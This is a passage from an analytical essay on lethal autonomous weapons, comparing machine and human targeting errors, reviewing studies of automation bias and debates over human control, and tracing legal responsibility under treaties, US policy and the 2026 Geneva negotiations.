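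One possible reason to prefer human judgement, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes, is that the machine's mistakes are worse. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as a soldier, it does more harm overall only if its average mistake is more than four times as harmful. This could happen if each of the soldier's mistakes killed one man he took for a fighter, and one in five of the machine's hit a school bus that resembled a troop carrier. But people also make terrible mistakes, and do terrible things deliberately, as at My Lai. A fair comparison would therefore count deaths as well as mistakes, and it could favour either the soldier or the machine.

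Another reason is that every copy of a program has the same faults. If 100 soldiers each make one decision, with an independent 20% chance of error, they will almost always make between 8 and 32 mistakes. Suppose instead that 100 drones with identical software each make one decision every evening. An average error rate of 5% could mean about five mistakes an evening, or none on nineteen evenings and 100 on the twentieth, when low sun causes the software to mistake every hoe for a rifle. A hundred wrongful strikes in one evening could destroy a town or widen a war.

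Shared faults also make the 5% figure less reliable. If the bad light occurs on one evening in twenty, a ten-evening trial has a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the army would then record an error rate of zero. An enemy who found the fault could also trigger it on purpose. But engineers can correct a shared fault in every drone with one update, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one unit at a time. Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either, because a whole company can have a bad commander or a bad week.

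Rare cases are the best reason to prefer the person. In the table below, both overall error rates match Danaher's, but the person does much better in the rare cases.

| Wrong decisions | 9,900 ordinary cases | 100 rare cases | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,970 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Machine | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The machine makes 60 more mistakes than the person in the rare cases and 1,560 fewer in the ordinary ones. Choosing the person for everything would make sense only if a mistake in a rare case were more than 26 times as bad as one in an ordinary case. That is plausible for a false warning of nuclear attack, but not for most decisions about a man on a road. Giving the rare cases to the person and the rest to the machine would be better still, if somebody could tell them apart in time.

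Not everyone accepts that adding up deaths is the right way to decide. Simpson and Müller (2015) observe in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that most defenders of these weapons argue from consequences, but their own defence starts from just war theory's view that rights don't simply add up across people. A reader who distrusts Danaher's calculation could therefore still accept the weapons.

### Cadets, students and a confident adviser

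In practice, armies more often pair a person with a machine than choose between them. The person may then rely on the machine's advice more than it deserves, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that deserves trust, which is called algorithm aversion.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

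Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

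In the easier rounds with an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience of AI.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish this. The cadets came from one country, took the test three years after the public did, knew more about AI and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The adjustment should remove some of that difference, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

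Each group switched about as often whether or not the adviser was a machine. But cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The paper describes this as justified confidence, which it would be in an army with honest testing. In the experiment, though, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were also trusting an uninformative label.

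Kahn and colleagues report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%), but the published counts suggest that these rates are a poor measure of distrust. If 702 people each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test involved an algorithm, there should have been about 1,560 easier rounds with an algorithm. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and didn't switch would then count as having rejected good advice.

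The destruction of the Iranian airliner in 1988 shows how hard it can be to tell the two biases apart. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected the ship's computer's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. But the crew also trusted the computer's readings for the reused track number, and both mistakes made them more likely to fire.

### Approving a strike in seconds

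The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, but an officer who approves a machine's recommendations may see a red box marked "HOSTILE" before she has looked at the man inside it. The experiment may therefore understate how often she would go along with a mistake. It also didn't test what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm and so nobody looks.

A better machine can make the person using it less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varied. An army may also give each person more to approve. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using the American Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war.

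Whether an officer's approval helps depends on how often she approves wrongful strikes and how often she refuses lawful ones. Suppose the machine recommends 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrongful, and a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed lawful target. An alert officer stops 80% of the wrongful strikes, a rushed one stops 10%, and both refuse 10% of the lawful strikes.

| | Wrongful strikes | Lawful targets missed | Total loss |
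|---|---|---|---|
| No officer | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Alert officer | 10 | 95 | 185 |
| Rushed officer | 45 | 95 | 500 |

The alert officer cuts the loss by more than half, while the rushed officer does slightly worse than no officer. At this rate of refusals, an officer has to stop at least 22% of the wrongful strikes to be worth having. One simple improvement would be to hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own view, as in the experiment. A drone crew over a town often has time for this, but a gun crew facing a missile doesn't.

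### Cold killing

Arkin assumes, as do Umbrello and colleagues, that soldiers' worst acts come from strong feelings. Renic and Schwarz reply that people have done much of the worst killing in history calmly. During the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the South African countryside in organised drives, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared women and children off the land. The Nazi camps sorted prisoners with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders judged progress by the body count, which encouraged soldiers to treat anyone in loose black clothes as an enemy.

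Renic and Schwarz use three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in killing: an authority approves it, the work becomes routine, and the victims stop seeming fully human. They think autonomous weapons encourage all three. Operators defer to a machine they don't fully understand, the job becomes a series of small technical tasks, and the target becomes a pattern in data. They argue that even with people at the controls, the American drone programme moved from targeting confirmed senior terrorists towards targeting less important men. Barack Obama later said he had to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

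Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide, and they accept that people are not a foolproof safeguard. Their examples show that calm does not protect against a wicked or careless policy, which is a serious gap in Arkin's case. But the examples don't show that a weapon that can't get angry is worse than an angry soldier when the policy is decent. Many of those who staffed the camps or took part in the drives could also have objected, and most carried on.

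Their history does show wrongs that the Iraq survey could not detect, because they were in the orders themselves. A soldier who burned farms on Kitchener's orders might truthfully have reported no misconduct. Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes includes pressure for a high body count, unclear orders and an enemy who is hard to identify. A robot does not get angry, but if its commanders score it by the number of enemies killed, it will pursue a high count without ever feeling revulsion.

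### Machines with good habits

The philosopher Don Howard accepts Arkin's standard that a weapon should do better than the average soldier, but doubts that written rules can meet it everywhere. He made this case in a law journal article, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (Howard, 2022), and a later version appeared as the Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*.

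Howard thinks rules would be enough to prevent some disasters. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. He argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired, because its orders would have included the hospital's coordinates. This is persuasive as long as someone has loaded the coordinates, but the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had never loaded the codes that might have identified the aircraft.

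Howard wants to add a system that learns to handle cases no rule covers. Its designers would train neural networks on moral examples until the system formed habits of response, much as parents bring up a child. Arkin objects that nobody could reliably predict what the machine would do or get it to give its reasons. Howard answers that soldiers are unpredictable too, and that the reasons people give for their moral choices are usually rationalisations after the fact, so he asks why we should demand more of a robot.

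One argument for human judgement is that a soldier's bad habit endangers the people near him, while an army can buy 10,000 copies of a drone that all share the same bad habit. Howard says we should value moral differences among robots as we do among people, and such differences would reduce this risk. But to get them, an army would have to train its drones separately, and inspectors would have to test each one. Howard relies on realistic performance tests to show that a weapon complies with the law, and this diversity would make those tests far more expensive.

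Howard is more convincing about the effects of distance. He doubts that remote warfare dehumanises drone operators, which a student had suggested to him as a reason to remove them. Operators often watch a target for hours and see his wife and children, which an artillery officer never does. Their high rates of combat stress suggest that many are far from dispassionate. Operators like these may be a better safeguard than Arkin's frightened infantryman or Renic and Schwarz's numbed technician.

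### Which comparison matters

It is fairer to compare autonomous weapons with real soldiers than with the ideal officer critics often use, who is rested, impartial and observant. Imagining such an officer helps in working out what the right decision would have been, but no army has enough people like that to send everywhere. If a weapon would kill fewer innocent people than the soldier available, it is hard to defend sending the soldier because an imaginary officer would have killed fewer still.

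Arkin's average soldier can still be a poor standard. Suppose that in a year, 90 out of 100 soldiers each make one wrongful attack and the other ten each make 20. That is 290 attacks in total, or 2.9 per soldier. A machine that makes 2.5 beats this average, and replacing every soldier with one would cut the total to 250. But the machine is worse than 90 of the soldiers, and replacing only the worst ten with soldiers like the rest would cut the total to 100.

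An army should decide whether to use an autonomous weapon by comparing it with the best arrangement of people and machines that it could use instead. For the drone over the town, this might be a trained officer who records her own judgement before seeing the software's, with a program that can block her shot but can't fire. An autonomous drone would have to do better than that pair on the same scenes, including rare and badly lit ones. An autonomous weapon might well do better against incoming missiles, where the officer has no time to contribute. But she does have time over the town, and the surveys and experiments so far give no good reason to think that the drone would do better without her.

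## What must a human decide under current law and policy, and who answers for the outcome?

Even if the drone over the town did better without the officer, the law might still require her to make the decision. Governments broadly agree that people must answer for what a weapon does, but disagree about how much those people must decide and how long before the strike they may decide it.

### Whom the treaties address

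Article 57 of Additional Protocol I assigns most of the precautions described earlier to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. Article 36 requires states to review the legality of each new weapon they develop or adopt. Neither the United States nor Turkey has joined the treaty, though customary law binds both.

The treaty does not specify who must call off an attack. It provides only that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful, so it can be argued that software that aborts the strike meets the duty, although the ICRC disagrees.

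Much therefore depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander sends the drone over the district for six hours and permits up to ten strikes on armed men. If the six hours are a single attack, she can arguably make the legal assessment before take-off, for the whole class of strikes she expects. If each missile is a separate attack, a general forecast will probably not be enough.

The difference matters most for proportionality. Suppose her staff expect two civilian deaths from the ten strikes and consider that acceptable for ten fighters. The forecast would be right if each strike had a 20% chance of killing one bystander, but also if nine strikes harmed nobody and the tenth killed two children standing beside an unimportant fighter. An officer who assessed the tenth strike on its own would probably stop it.

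Several governments have left room for assessment in advance. Before the expert group in Geneva adopted its report in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Italy described control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An earlier summary by the group's chair, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, would have had a human operator or commander exercise judgement over "the operational context", partly through constraints on the weapon.

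A commander can hardly avoid assessing attacks in advance when she uses a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and doing so is fairly safe because the crew can see who else is nearby. During a six-hour mission over a town, the facts behind her assessment can change several times. The longer the mission and the broader the class of target, the less her assessment applies to the eventual strike.

### Appropriate judgement and meaningful control

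Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) treats the revised directive as current policy as of May 2026, and the American position in Geneva that autumn was consistent with it.

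The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase refers to human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who chose the district, the hours and the class of target might satisfy this requirement without supervising the weapon afterwards. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further instructions.

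The main rival phrase is "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group held that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks it. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only for weapons they meaningfully control.

"Meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate", but philosophers have tried to define it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and their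 own moral responsibility for its effects. A drone that ignored washing on a line, a sign that a family was present, would fail the tracking condition if the family's presence mattered to its commander, even if she understood the machine well.

The United States argues that no single threshold suits every weapon. The Lieber Institute's article suggests, persuasively, that a defence against incoming drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition (a missile that circles while it looks for a target) over a city. The article also warns that a rigid requirement of meaningful control could force operators to operate weapons manually at all times. This is a fair objection to some versions of the requirement, but not to the philosophers' version, because a weapon could meet both their conditions without anyone steering it.

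The two phrases place the burden of proof differently. Campaigners consider a weapon without meaningful control impermissible, and would want outsiders to be able to check whether that control exists. Under the directive, the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons and can revise the policy. The Lieber Institute's article is largely sympathetic to the American approach, but accepts that flexible judgement can become a formality and cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target.

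### The wording of September 2026

For years the drafts in Geneva called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Forty-two countries noted "growing convergence" around the phrase in *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025). But according to the Lieber Institute's article, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

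The report that the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states that week to put "human" before both nouns. Greece also preferred the old word order but told the meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, that it accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The new order avoids the exact words the Americans had rejected, which may be why it won consensus.

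The report's other uses of the word "human" are less contested. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report as saying that these weapons can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the agreed measures include operation under a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. Nobody can transfer responsibility for a weapon's use to a machine.

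Two draft provisions that bear on coded constraints were left out of the adopted text. The draft that Human Rights Watch praised would have ensured that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. After the adoption, France listed limits on a system changing its own parameters among the things still missing. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. Of the draft's provisions, this one came closest to addressing the people who build the weapons. The chair dropped it, explaining in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist.

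### The Review Conference

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. At its Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the parties endorsed the September text but could not agree to negotiate a treaty from it. They instructed the experts to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, "without prejudging its nature", and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

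| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states, including Austria and Brazil | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
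| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The US also saw no proof that these weapons need new legal limits. Russia agreed that existing law is enough. It told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for compliance, but that each state should choose what form that control takes. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that Russia also raised procedural objections in November.

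Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a protocol. Austria had already warned that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had left open. Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reported that the ICRC regretted the outcome. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC again called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. In August it had also proposed restricting the use of autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The first ban would make a drone that targets armed men illegal, whatever constraints its engineers had coded.

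The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a majority. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. A protocol without them would bind only the states that joined it, which is the best argument for the slower consensus route. But the experts will need consensus again in 2028, so waiting may not bring those governments any closer to accepting binding limits.

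No treaty requires a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. People must still comply with the existing rules on attacks, and the September text adds non-binding guidance.

### Four men at a collapsed house

Suppose the commander sends the drone to search the district for armed men. A house has collapsed, and four village guards, civilians taking no part in the fighting, are digging for their neighbours with rifles slung on their backs. They meet every condition on the drone's list, and nobody wrote an exception for people engaged in a rescue, so the drone kills all four with its software running exactly as written.

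Andreas Matthias, who later criticised the ethical governor, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's act only if they could know what it would do and had some control over it. When a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what they do.

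The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), asking whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict its choices. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

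The gap is narrower in the guards' case than either philosopher's argument suggests. The drone's list is fixed, and although nobody foresaw this particular rescue, anyone who read the list carefully could have foreseen that the drone would attack armed men even when they were harmless. A learned component would be harder to assess. If the drone had a rescue detector that failed because the men were covered in dust, perhaps nobody could have predicted the failure.

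The state would be responsible in any case. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Compensation could help the guards' families if a court or the government accepted that there had been a violation, but it would not establish which person should have acted differently.

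### Accepting responsibility before the mission

Arkin's design for the ethical governor includes a "responsibility advisor", the software interface that people use before a mission and during overrides. It informs the operator of the obligations to use force and her responsibility for them, and the weapon stays unavailable until she explicitly accepts. In the case of the collapsed house, the log would show that the commander had read "engage armed men in the district" and accepted it.

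Investigators would have a name within minutes, which is an advantage over a system where everyone can blame someone else. But the advisor can display only the rules that somebody wrote. Nobody had written an exception for rescuers, so she could not have learned from her screen that it was missing. Her acceptance shows that she knew the order but does not establish that she knew this risk.

Taddeo and Blanchard call such acceptance a "moral gambit" in a 2022 article on responsibility. The person uses the weapon despite the uncertainty, hopes that nothing unforeseen happens, and agrees to take the blame if it does. They consider this permissible for non-lethal systems but not for lethal ones. That seems right for the guards, who had not agreed to have their lives risked. The advisor would be more useful if it also listed what the testers had left out. A commander who was told that "no test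 scene showed armed civilians at work" would have known which risk they were accepting, and could have kept the drone away from the village.

### The commander as a superior

Under the long-standing doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes she did not order, which is its appeal for autonomous systems. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, applies the doctrine to crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

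But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for launching it herself. If she honestly believed that it would attack only fighters, and had test results to support this, she probably lacked the intent that most war crimes require. In that case, no individual would be guilty of a crime for the guards' deaths.

Her position changes the next morning, once she has seen the video. If she sends the same drone out again that evening without a new limit, and it kills another group of rescuers, she can no longer plead ignorance. She may not have intended to kill civilians, but a tribunal that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt could convict her. Command responsibility, understood loosely as a duty to learn what one's weapons do, therefore applies much better to the second strike than to the first.

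### Directives written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Susannah Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive that tells doctors what treatment to give if a patient later cannot decide. It would cover weapons that act too fast for people, or over periods too long for anyone to stay alert. Commanders would deliberate beforehand, authorise actions for specified future circumstances, and remain responsible for those actions.

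Writing such a directive might have saved the guards. If the commander had spent an afternoon writing it with a lawyer, an engineer and somebody who knew the district, one of them could well have asked what innocent reasons armed men might have for gathering. People are more likely to notice a missing exception in that discussion than when responding to an on-screen prompt to accept. But if nobody had thought of a collapsed house, the directive would have authorised the strike just as the list did.

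The medical comparison weakens here. When a patient's directive doesn't fit what has happened, a doctor or relative can ask what the patient would have wanted. A drone with a coded directive has nobody to ask this about the commander unless it can recognise the poor fit and call someone. The patient also consents to risks to his own body, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk.

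### Sharing the blame

Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that many people share responsibility for autonomous weapons, including developers and the commanders who set the conditions of use. In the case of the collapsed house, several people each had part of the missing knowledge. The integrator knew that householders in the district carried rifles, the testers knew that every armed man in their scenes was a fighter, and the commander may have heard that a house had fallen down.

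The integrator can be at fault for not telling the developers, the testers for accepting a narrow set of scenes, and the commander for not asking what the drone would do near the ruins. One person's fault does not reduce another's. This way of assigning fault fails when an organisation divides the work so finely that nobody has a duty to connect the facts, a problem close to Schwarz's worry about narrow roles.

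The duty is harder to assign when a weapon is networked. An article on EJIL: Talk! points out that the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the launcher that fires may change from one strike to the next. The people responsible for each part may therefore not know, when they finish their work, which weapon their part will belong to. An army can address this by naming one officer who must approve the combination before it is used.

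### When the engineer has settled the result

A gunsmith can predict that somebody will misuse one of his rifles, but another person decides each time whether to fire. When an autonomous weapon fires on targets that pass a set threshold, nobody makes that later decision. Suppose an army's drones carry out 2,000 strikes a year, and 95% of the targets that pass the threshold are lawful. About 100 strikes will be wrongful. The engineer who set the threshold can estimate that number in advance but can't know who will be killed, and so meets Matthias's requirement of knowledge for the total but not for any single death.

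An engineer who sets the threshold is doing something like writing a standing order. A commander who can see and change the threshold adopts it when she launches the drone. But if the supplier has locked or hidden it, the engineer has made part of the decision that Article 57 assigns to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", without clearly being one of them.

The law has few ways to hold such an engineer liable. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must generally do so for the purpose of facilitating it, and hardly any engineer wants a drone to kill rescuers. Civil claims have also failed. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that built the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case against both, holding that nobody owed the passengers a duty of reasonable care in such a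 wartime encounter. No court examined the system's design. In 1996 the American government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

With an omitted exception, unlike a threshold, the engineer has no error rate to calculate. Blame depends on whether the team looked for missing cases, for example by showing its scenes to people from similar districts, and whether it told the army what it had not tested. If the supplier disclosed that the drone had never encountered armed civilians at work, much of the responsibility passes to whoever used it in the village anyway. If the supplier knew this and did not disclose it, the commander has a good defence but the supplier does not. After the first report of the dead guards, leaving the list unchanged is a decision that somebody should have to sign.

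The same standard should apply when a missing exception stops a strike. At the barn, a drone that obeyed the 100-metre rule would let the militia burn 60 villagers, and Article 57 would help little in assigning blame because there would have been no attack. An army that investigates only wrongful strikes will give its engineers a reason to make systems refuse to fire by default, even in cases like the barn.
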